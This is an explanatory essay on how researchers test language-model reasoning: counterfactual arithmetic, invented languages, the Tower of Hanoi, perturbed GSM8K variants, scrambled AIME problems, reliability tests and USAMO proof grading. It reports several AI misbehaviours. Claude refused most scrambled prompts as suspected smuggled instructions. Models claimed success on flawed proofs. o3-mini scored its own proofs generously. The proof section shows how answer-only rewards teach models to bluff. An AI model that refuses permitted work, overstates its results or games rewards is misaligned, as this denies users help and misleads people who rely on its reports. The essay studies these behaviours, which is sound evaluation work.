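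These few examples come from one model. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needs a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The examples show that a model's explanation can differ from the way it reached its answer, but not how often this happens.

### Arithmetic in base nine

A shortcut for last digits works only while the rules stay the same. In base nine there are nine digits, 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 36 and 58, start with 6 + 8, which is fourteen, or one nine and five left over. Write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1 again:

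36 + 58 = 105 (base nine)

In base nine, 36 + 58 = 105. In base ten, the same sum is 33 + 53 = 86, and 105 in base nine is 81 + 0 + 5 = 86. Someone who added in base ten out of habit would write 94, which contains a digit that base nine doesn't have.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on sums like this and on ten other familiar tasks with changed rules, such as predicting what a program does if lists are numbered from one instead of zero. The models had some success but did much worse than on the ordinary versions, so the ordinary scores had overstated how well they could use the underlying procedure.

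Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a model is reciting. A fairer comparison is a person with a pencil and plenty of time, who could probably get nearly all of these sums right. The models of 2023 often could not, even when they wrote out their steps. Training for step-by-step reasoning has improved greatly since then, so the size of the gap Wu found is now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful, and researchers have applied a milder form of it to school word problems by changing names and numbers.

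### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the strong version of the idea behind "stochastic parrot", a well-known 2021 phrase for language models. On this view, models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. The researchers described in plain English fictional languages with altered rules, gave no sample sentences, and asked models to use them. A correct answer would look very unlike ordinary text, so a model that relied only on familiar patterns should fail.

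They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Each produced 50 answers for every rule. None of these is a leading model by late 2026 standards, and the researchers chose some for openness or simplicity rather than strength.

In one experiment, models wrote an ordinary story, then another ordinary story after seeing a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, and finally a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's typical story, the share of rare pairs was 0%, 0.2% and 57% respectively. If the model had simply echoed the prompt, the last two figures would have been about the same. The Llama base model barely used the rare pairs even when told to.

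In another experiment, models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". For example, "She opened the door" might become "She opened dance-qw the door". Models tended to add a verb close in meaning to the main one. When the instructions said that the extra verb should be unrelated and feel random, every model added verbs that were less similar to the main ones. Adding an unrelated verb goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

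The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task, the first system marked the past with -qw, the present with -jx and the future with -kz, while the second used -jx for the past, -kz for the present and -qw for the future. A model that copied -qw would turn a past event into a future one. A model had to follow about 15 such rules at once. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, which is easy to do, but some translations were exactly right.

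The last task had about 17 rules and used mostly numbers and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common with the correct answer) to 1 (identical to it), Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama had 0. Qwen without reasoning has the same parameters but scored no higher than GPT-4o, so most of the difference came from letting the model work through the rules before answering.

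The number of rules did not fully explain which tasks were hard. Writing a story in rare letter pairs has essentially one rule, but most models did worse on it than on the verb tasks, which have two or three. Difficulty seemed to depend more on whether the answer could contain ordinary English. This comparison is exploratory because the tasks were scored differently, but it suggests that models have difficulty applying a familiar operation to unfamiliar symbols.

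The first of Zimmerman and colleagues' two conclusions is that models form abstractions based on meaning, because word patterns alone can't easily explain exact translations under so many unusual rules. This seems right, but the claim is modest. Some successes are enough to refute the strong parrot view, and the researchers say they have not shown human-like understanding or reasoning.

The second conclusion is that existing benchmarks need better construct validity. OLMo-2 scored 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, and 87.6% on GSM8K, yet it failed at the number-and-punctuation language. The researchers considered whether their tasks measure something else, but rejected this because they think abstraction from meaning is part of what people call reasoning.

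That argument is weaker, because failing a harder and less familiar test does not show that the ordinary test is invalid. The study also has no human scores, and many people would probably fail to apply 17 new rules correctly on the first attempt. But the result does show that a score of 85.6% on instruction following does not mean the model follows 85.6% of whatever instructions it gets.

### The Tower of Hanoi

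The Tower of Hanoi is an old puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

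Models have certainly seen this solution, which is a standard example in programming courses. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether models could carry it out. They used this puzzle and three others because they could make each one longer without changing its rules and check every move with a simulator. They compared the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that didn't reason first, and also tested o3-mini.

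The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On long puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

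Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple study within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the study counted unsolvable cases of River Crossing as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and there is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. It tested models only on solvable versions, and they solved some with more than 100 pairs. The Apple study's River Crossing result is therefore weak evidence of a limit on reasoning.

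Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions don't fit in the space available. Each move takes about 10 tokens (pieces of words), so the lists get long quickly. The last column of this table assumes that a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 150 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 53% |
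| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

The token limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000, so 15 disks were impossible. But the models started failing at around eight disks, where the list takes only a few thousand tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Lawsen had assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks and explained the failures. After correcting this, Lawsen put the limit at 12 or 13 disks and conceded that most models failed well before it. Lawsen's revised explanation is that models choose to stop early, and the evidence for this is a model's remark, posted on Twitter, that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

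The last column of the table suggests another explanation. A model that steadily gets one move in a hundred wrong would go from fairly reliable at four disks to failing almost every time at eight, with no sudden change in its ability. Lawsen gives a similar calculation but objects that models can notice their limits and adapt. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got longer. The length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation either, because *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that models still struggled at around eight disks when they solved the puzzle in smaller stages.

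Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. A working program is a much more sensible answer than 32,767 typed moves, but it is less convincing evidence of reasoning because many textbooks print this program. A puzzle with one unusual extra rule would be a better test, since the model would have to change the program instead of remembering it.

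The dispute is partly about what counts as being able to use a rule. A person who knows the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but slips on move 140 still understands the puzzle, and most of us would say the same of a model. But knowing the method isn't enough if the task is to carry out a long procedure without mistakes and without being able to run a program.

### Long procedures and newer models

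A later study suggests why long procedures are fragile. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote down the current equation after every step, so that each new step depended only on the last line:

−4(2x + 13) = −132
2x + 13 = 33
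2x = 20
x = 10

Another version listed only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides") and not the equations they produced. The version that wrote out the current equation learned from fewer examples and was more accurate, and when its answer was correct, its steps were more likely to be correct too. In separate experiments with artificial data, models trained on short chains of steps could combine those steps into much longer chains. This is evidence against the view that models can only repeat solutions of a length they have seen.

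Writing down every equation made the model less accurate when the researchers replaced its next step with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver could undo. With a one-in-five chance of this at each step, the version that wrote down every equation got 333 answers right, while the version that wrote down none got 473. Nadgir and colleagues found that the first version tended to make an error in the current equation and then carry it through everything that followed.

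In the Tower of Hanoi, the position of the disks is the equivalent of the current equation. According to Lawsen, models usually listed the moves without writing down the positions. To choose move 200, such a model has to work out the position from the previous 199 moves. Writing down the position after each move should help, but one wrong position would spoil the rest of the solution unless the model checked it.

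These tests mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to the best models of late 2026. Models that contradict their own examples are probably rare now, given how seldom o3-mini did so. Unfamiliar symbols should also be less of a problem, since step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen so much. A model that can run code doesn't need to type out thousands of moves.

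When a model answers without written steps, its explanation probably still doesn't match its method, because it still learns from people's explanations. A familiar format can also still override an instruction. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, sometimes chose one of the listed answers instead of "none", though step-by-step reasoning might have helped it.

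## School arithmetic problems and their altered versions

Adding in base nine is unusual for anyone, but a milder test keeps the ordinary rules of arithmetic and changes only the story or the numbers, so anyone who can solve the original problem should also be able to solve the altered one. Many such tests start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. GPT-4 solved 92% of the test questions in 2023, which left later models little room to improve.

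Testers usually show a model eight solved problems and then ask a new one. A program looks for the number after the words "The final answer is" and, if the phrase is missing, takes the last number in the reply. If the correct answer is 14, a model that ended with "She has 14 rolls left out of 48" would get no credit, because the program would take 48 as its answer. Some answers marked wrong are therefore not mistakes in arithmetic.

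### One problem, its template and a distracting clause

Here is a problem in the style of GSM8K:

*Nadia bakes 48 rolls. She sells 6 bags of 5 rolls each and gives 4 rolls to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left?*

48 − 6 × 5 − 4 = 14

A model that answers 14 may have worked it out, or it may have memorised the answer in training. To tell the two apart, a researcher can turn the problem into a template:

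*{Name} bakes {x} {food}, sells {y} bags of {z} each and gives {w} to a {person}. How many {food} does {name} have left?*

answer = x − y·z − w, where x > y·z + w

The condition keeps the answer above zero. A program can fill in the blanks as often as the researcher likes. For example, Tomás might bake 87 muffins, sell 8 bags of 9 and give 7 to a cousin. The correct answer is then 8, so a memorised answer of 14 would be wrong. An altered question that the same skill should still solve is called a perturbed variant.

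Another kind of variant adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer, such as "3 of the rolls are slightly smaller than the others". Nadia still has 14 rolls. A model that has learned to use every number in the problem might subtract the 3 and answer 11.

Instead of using a template, researchers can have people write new questions of the same kind. No model can have memorised these, but they may be a little harder or easier than the originals. A template keeps the structure of the original question, which makes the comparison closer, but it tests only whether a model can handle new names and numbers in a familiar problem.

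### New problems of the same kind

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. They matched these to GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

Some models did worse on the new problems, by as much as 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the final one. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at nearly every size, while the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if leaked questions had raised their scores. This relationship explained about a third of the variation in the models' ranks.

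But a model whose score fell from 80% to 70% still solved most of the problems it had never seen. Zhang and colleagues concluded that all the models could generalise to new problems to some extent.

### The claim that models do not reason

Later in 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, although GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

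The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more. In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% across the models, and even GPT-4o's fell by about a third.

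Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. The kiwi result fits this fairly well. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all of them is a good rule for getting marks, but it fails when one of the numbers is irrelevant. Children learn the same rule, though. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils combined the numbers and gave an age. Few people would conclude that those children couldn't reason at all, since their mistake reflects what school problems had taught them to expect at least as much as any weakness in their reasoning.

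The smaller drops on new names and numbers are weaker evidence, partly because it is easy to misjudge how much chance contributes. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 5,000 variants as 50 exams of 100 questions each. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, scored at least 12 points higher on its best exam than on its worst, which they considered a sign of fragility. Suppose a model simply has an 80% chance of solving each problem. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of

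√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or four points, and the best and worst of 50 such exams typically differ by about 18 points. So a gap of 12 points does not call for any special explanation. It does mean that the model gets some problems right with one set of numbers and wrong with another, which a careful pupil would do less often.

### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 pieces of evidence

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the main comparison for 20 of the 25 models, all of them open-weight. For 12 of the 20, the drop was no larger than chance would explain.

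The difficulty is that the 50 versions of one question are not independent. If a pupil doesn't know how to work out a discount, then 50 discount problems with different names and prices will all come out wrong. Those 50 mistakes tell the teacher one thing about the pupil. The standard way to allow for this is to calculate an effective number of answers,

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m the number of versions per question, and ρ the correlation between two answers to versions of the same question. With 5,000 answers, 50 versions each and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 5,000 / 15.7, or about 318. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is then 4.4 points in either direction, compared with 1.1 points for 5,000 independent answers. If a model always gets either all or none of the versions right, the effective number falls to 100.

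It would also be wasteful to ignore the templates and compare two overall averages, because some questions are much harder than others and that difference has nothing to do with memorisation. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a model with a random effect for each question:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·V + uₜ

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, p / (1 − p) is the odds, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random effect uₜ raises or lowers the odds for every question made from template t, and is higher for easier templates. So b₁ measures how the odds change when a variant replaces an original from the same template.

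The same effect can look negligible on easy questions and serious on hard ones. Suppose b₁ is −0.5, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.61. Accuracy would then fall from 95% on the original question to 92% on its variants for an easy template, and from 50% to 38% for a harder one.

To estimate the uncertainty in b₁, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula again. They did this 2,000 times for each model. Drawing whole templates instead of single answers kept each template's 50 versions together. They counted the drop as statistically significant if b₁ was negative in nearly all the repetitions.

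Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop by this standard. If variants made no difference to any model, a 5% threshold would still flag about one in 20, so eight is too many to attribute to chance. For the other 12, the data do not rule out chance. With 100 original questions, each in a single version, the test could easily miss a drop of two or three points. Długosz and colleagues describe the effect as much less common than the Apple study implied, which is fair, but some of those 12 models may well have a small drop.

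### Larger numbers and other causes

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this and reported no significant increase in the range, but Długosz and colleagues compared the two distributions and found that the share of numbers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, all the models would score lower on the variants. The agreement among the 25 models is therefore weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be.

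They measured the burden of numbers in a problem by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

γ is 3.76 for Nadia's problem, which uses 48, 6, 5 and 4, and 4.64 for Tomás's, which uses 87, 8, 9 and 7. It goes up by one for each extra digit, which suits language models because they split long numbers into pieces.

When the researchers added γ to the formula, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They think trouble with large numbers should not count as a failure of reasoning. For most purposes that seems right, since a calculator would fix it. But they also cite work by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers made models set up the problem wrongly, so having a program do the arithmetic was not always enough. A pupil who can solve "6 bags of 5" but gets confused by "614 bags of 583" has not fully learned the method either.

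The researchers then gave the eight models four other prompts. One reworded the solved examples, and another also arranged them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The last two asked for a short Python program in place of a written solution, so that the computer did the arithmetic. In five models the drop was no longer significant with any of these prompts. The most informative cases were these:

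| Model | What happened with the other prompts | Likely cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | Drop remained with both written formats, disappeared with programs | Arithmetic with larger numbers |
| gemma-2b | Drop remained after rewording, disappeared with headings | Losing track of which number belonged to what |
| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B | Drop appeared only with the original prompt | Patterns learned from GSM8K-style text |
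| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy fell sharply with both written formats, and many answers were blank | Coping with an unfamiliar layout and the problem together |

A vanishing gap between scores on the originals and the variants isn't always a good sign. The gap can also shrink because a model can't handle the new layout and does badly on both, as Llama-3-8B does.

Długosz and colleagues call these causes hypotheses, and they should probably be treated with caution. The table depends on whether a result was significant with one prompt and not with another, and two nearly identical drops can fall on opposite sides of the significance cut-off. In another model, Phi-3.5-mini, the drop with one of the program prompts had a p-value of 0.0495, just under the cut-off of 0.05. Still, the table makes it hard to believe that a single defect, such as an inability to reason, caused all of the drops.

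In their re-analysis, Długosz and colleagues left out the questions with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest effects in the Apple study, and a set with extra steps. They also left out GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview because of cost and technical limits. The models they tested have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. So the kiwi result still stands for the models of its time, and we can't infer much from either study about the best models of late 2026.

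### Scrambled competition problems

For stronger models, word problems with new names are too easy to be very useful as tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) instead uses problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and scrambles their text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. In one version, the words run in reverse order. In another, two problems alternate word by word, and the model has to solve only the first. In a third, called a snake, the letters fill a grid from left to right on the first line, from right to left on the second, and so on.

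In nearly every version the prompt explains the rule in plain English, and a person with pen and paper could recover the original exactly. These were the average drops in accuracy for five of the eight models:

| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open-weight) | 53% |

Claude's figure is misleading because Claude refused most of the prompts with scrambled letters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to mistake them for attempts to smuggle in forbidden instructions. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem.

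The results are good evidence that the contest scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini do not depend on the usual appearance of the questions. But Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the snake ran horizontally and 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. Reading down a column means assembling words from single letters, while language models take in text as larger pieces. The researchers also cut answers off at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so a model that used many tokens to unscramble the text had fewer left for the mathematics.

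Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the open-weight models is overfitted to standard formatting. The scrambled problems don't fully support this conclusion, because a model can't reason about a question it hasn't recovered. Their second experiment avoids this objection. They put several ordinary problems into one prompt, had the model solve them in order and marked only the last. All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone. Measurements inside some of the models suggested one possible reason. The middle and later layers still gave 10 to 16.5% of their attention (the weight a model puts on each earlier piece of text) to the unrelated earlier problems while the model worked on the last one.

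Unlike templates, scrambling leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that had memorised an AIME problem could unscramble enough of it to recognise it and then give the stored answer. Golikov and colleagues kept the numbers fixed so that harder arithmetic could not explain a drop in scores, but this means a small drop does not rule out memorisation. Problems from a contest held after the model's training would avoid both difficulties.

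### Right once and right every time

These results are all averages, so they don't show where a model that is right 97% of the time makes its mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, is designed to measure whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 prompts, grouped in families of four. One public question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

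According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of an initial question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. The models answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. Kelly and colleagues report three main measures:

- **pass@1** is the share of single answers that are correct.
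- **family pass@4** is the share of families that a model solves at least once when it has four attempts.
- **family pass^4** is the share of families in which it gets every prompt right on each of four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.

A model needs only one success to score on the "@" measure, but a single failure counts against it on the "^" measure. The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

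Suppose a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, like rolls of a die. The chance of getting all four prompts in a family right once is

0.97⁴ = 0.885

or 88.5%. This is close to the reported 85.8%, and it would be natural to conclude that the mistakes are scattered at random. But family pass^4 requires 16 correct answers, and

0.97¹⁶ = 0.614

so with independent mistakes the models would have cleared only about 61% of the families. They did much better than that, which means that their mistakes cluster. At the other extreme, a model that always failed on the same 3% of families and never anywhere else would have scored 97%.

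The top models are closer to the second case, but they don't fail any family entirely, since their family pass@4 is 100%. They failed to clear 14.2% of the families, or about 19 of 136. If all their wrong answers fell within those families, they would get roughly 79% of the answers there right, because 3 / 14.2 gives an error rate of 21%. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the best score, the same calculation gives about ten families and 71%. These figures are rough, but they show fairly clearly that the models are dependable on most kinds of easy question and erratic on a few.

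Many of the erratic ones involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026) breaks this down further in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, with mistakes about position, direction or a path through an image making up 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so prompts with pictures produced wrong answers at least about twice as often as those without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, since extra arithmetic does little to correct a miscount.

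The clustering of mistakes matters when a model has to carry out a long task alone. Rojas points out that a model with 97% accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps. If mistakes were independent, this would happen from 23 steps on. If they cluster, the failure rate depends on which kinds of steps the task includes. A task with 23 steps of copying and adding might nearly always succeed. Reading positions off a diagram, at 79% accuracy per step, would succeed five times in a row only 31% of the time. A user who knows which steps are weak can check only those.

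The test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The results therefore don't show that the best models fail 14% of all easy tasks, since questions that every model always answers correctly could not be included.

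The questions are also not quite as easy for people as the name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each initial question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with 96% to 98% for the top models. If a person's slips were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get four related questions right 68% of the time. People's slips are probably not independent, and a person who looks again usually notices a miscount. But there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%, because that would require people to answer 16 questions per family.

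Differences among the leading models also need some caution, because with 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Rojas notes that Google's own margins come from resampling whole families, the same precaution that Długosz and colleagues took with templates. The gap between strong and weak models is much larger than these margins. The weakest of the 18 cleared 18.6% of the families, though it solved nearly all of them at least once.

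### Four explanations for a drop, and how to separate them

When a model does worse on variants than on the originals, it may have memorised the originals, met harder numbers, stumbled over an unfamiliar format or simply been unreliable all along. The drop alone doesn't distinguish these, but a further test often can:

| Explanation | Further test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
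| Memorised answers | Change one number in the original | The model often gives the old answer |
| Harder numbers | Use small numbers, or let the model run a program | The gap closes |
| Unfamiliar format | Put the originals into the new format | The originals become just as hard |
| Unreliability | Ask each original many times | The originals fail about as often as the variants |

Of the four, memorisation undermines the original score most, because the model may not have had the skill at all. If the score dropped because the numbers were harder or the format was strange, the original score is still valid within limits, such as "problems with numbers under 100, laid out in the usual way". If the model is unreliable, its average score is still right, but any single answer is less trustworthy.

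An unreliable model can also appear to have memorised its answers if the researcher builds variants only from the originals it got right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem, old or new. Its score on the selected originals is 100% by construction, and it then scores 90% on the variants. That looks like a drop of ten points, although the model has memorised nothing. Asking the selected originals again would reveal the error, because the model would score 90% on those too. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not select questions in this way, but they had only one original for every 50 variants, so chance had a large effect on the score for the originals.

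Even if a model's score does not drop on altered problems, the model may have practised on thousands of problems of the same type. It could then handle any names and numbers a template produces and still fail when the structure is new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice explained newer models' lead on GSM8K, and testing with templates would not have revealed this. The GSM-Symbolic variants have also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Google keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private to prevent such training, and it is running a public competition until December 15 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

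## Olympiad mathematics, from final answers to full proofs

Like school word problems, the problems that Golikov and colleagues scrambled from the AIME, an American contest, have numerical answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. The best scorers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they write proofs for six problems over two days. Expert graders give each proof up to seven points, for a maximum of 42.

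A contestant can be good at one and bad at the other. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n. It holds for n = 1, 2, 3 and every other number up to 39, but

40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41²

Contest problems rarely contain such traps, and a pattern that holds in ten cases usually holds in all of them. A contestant who trusts the pattern gets full marks on the AIME, but gets very little on the USAMO without a proof, even if the pattern is real.

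MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia, tests models on both final-answer and proof contests as soon as the problems come out (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). Each model answers every question four times. A program checks the numerical answers, and two human judges mark each proof. The leaderboard flags any model released after the contest, since it may have seen the questions. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that AIME 2024 had leaked into training data, so this precaution seems justified. On AIME 2025, GPT-5 scored 95%, compared with 84% for the top 1% of human participants, though GPT-5 came out months after the contest.

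### Six proofs in March 2025

The same kind of model did far worse on proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or in the final selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them marked each solution.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%, and earned nearly all of them on the two easiest problems. Seven other models, including o1-pro and Claude 3.7, scored under 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. Three models from April and May 2025, added later, scored between 19% and 30%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on MathArena, puts the best score for a model released before the contest at just under 5%, apparently because it counts Gemini as released afterward.

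The graders recorded the first mistake in each solution, most often a step that did not follow or that the model had not justified. o3-mini tended to call essential steps "trivial". Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. Gemini cited theorems that the graders could not find. Most models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Their algebra was mostly good.

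People who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 stated that it had no rigorous proof. The models had what this report calls formulaic competence in proofs. The form of the proofs also misled models used as graders. Even with the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9.

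### Rewarding an answer and rewarding an argument

Training offers one explanation. Developers of reasoning models often used a reward like the one for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which depended on the final answer and the layout:

reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if it is not

An invalid argument that ends in the right number earns as much as a valid one. Suppose a model can either trust a pattern from small cases, which gives the right answer to 80% of training problems, or derive the answer properly, which takes longer and succeeds on 70%. Training strengthens whichever habit earns more on average:

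| Habit | Reward for the right answer | Reward from a careful proof grader | Reward from a grader that accepts 90% of bluffs with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the pattern | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Derive the answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With these made-up numbers, rewarding correct final answers trains the model to guess. Grading the proofs fixes this only if the grader reliably rejects flawed proofs, and o3-mini would have been a poor grader in 2025.

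The evidence that this happened to real models is indirect. Petrov and colleagues noticed that many models put a final answer in a box, as training had required, even on problems that had no final answer. Problem 5 asked for all values of k with a certain property. QwQ, an open-weight model, correctly worked out that every even number has it, then put only the number 2 in the box. Training on boxed answers fairly clearly caused this mistake. The same training plausibly caused the unjustified steps too, but that is an inference.

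Some of the gap also came from difficulty. Problem 3 was a game between Alice and Bob, and most models named the wrong winner, so they would have failed even if only the answer had counted. Nobody graded the models' proofs on AIME-level problems, which would have separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of requiring a proof.

Some developers have since described training that rewards models for their arguments. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and used its grades to reward another model for writing them. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a DeepSeek model using the DeepSeekMath-V2 procedure scored 86% on the December 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate proof contest, which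 would have put it among the top three human contestants. The contest's graders knew the solutions came from AI when they marked them. The procedure also affects how the model works on a problem at test time, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of training.

OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* mentions that a "general-purpose reasoning model" scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. The best public models that MathArena tested on the same six problems scored slightly under 40%. So within four months of the USAMO study, at least one unreleased model could write olympiad proofs. Graded proofs may well have been part of its training, but OpenAI's description neither confirms this nor rules it out.

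### The USAMO a year later

MathArena repeated the exercise with the 2026 contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. GPT-5.5, which came out the month after the contest, scored 98%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, scored 61%.

This time a jury of three models did the first round of grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, and the researchers had to revise most of these heavily. Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard style, so that presentation would matter less. Then GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude each gave a mark out of seven. If the marks nearly agreed, the lowest one counted, because model graders tend to be generous. Otherwise each grader saw all three assessments and marked again. These were the results for the jury, for its members separately, and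 after people had reviewed every solution:

| Solutions by | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Gemini alone | Claude alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
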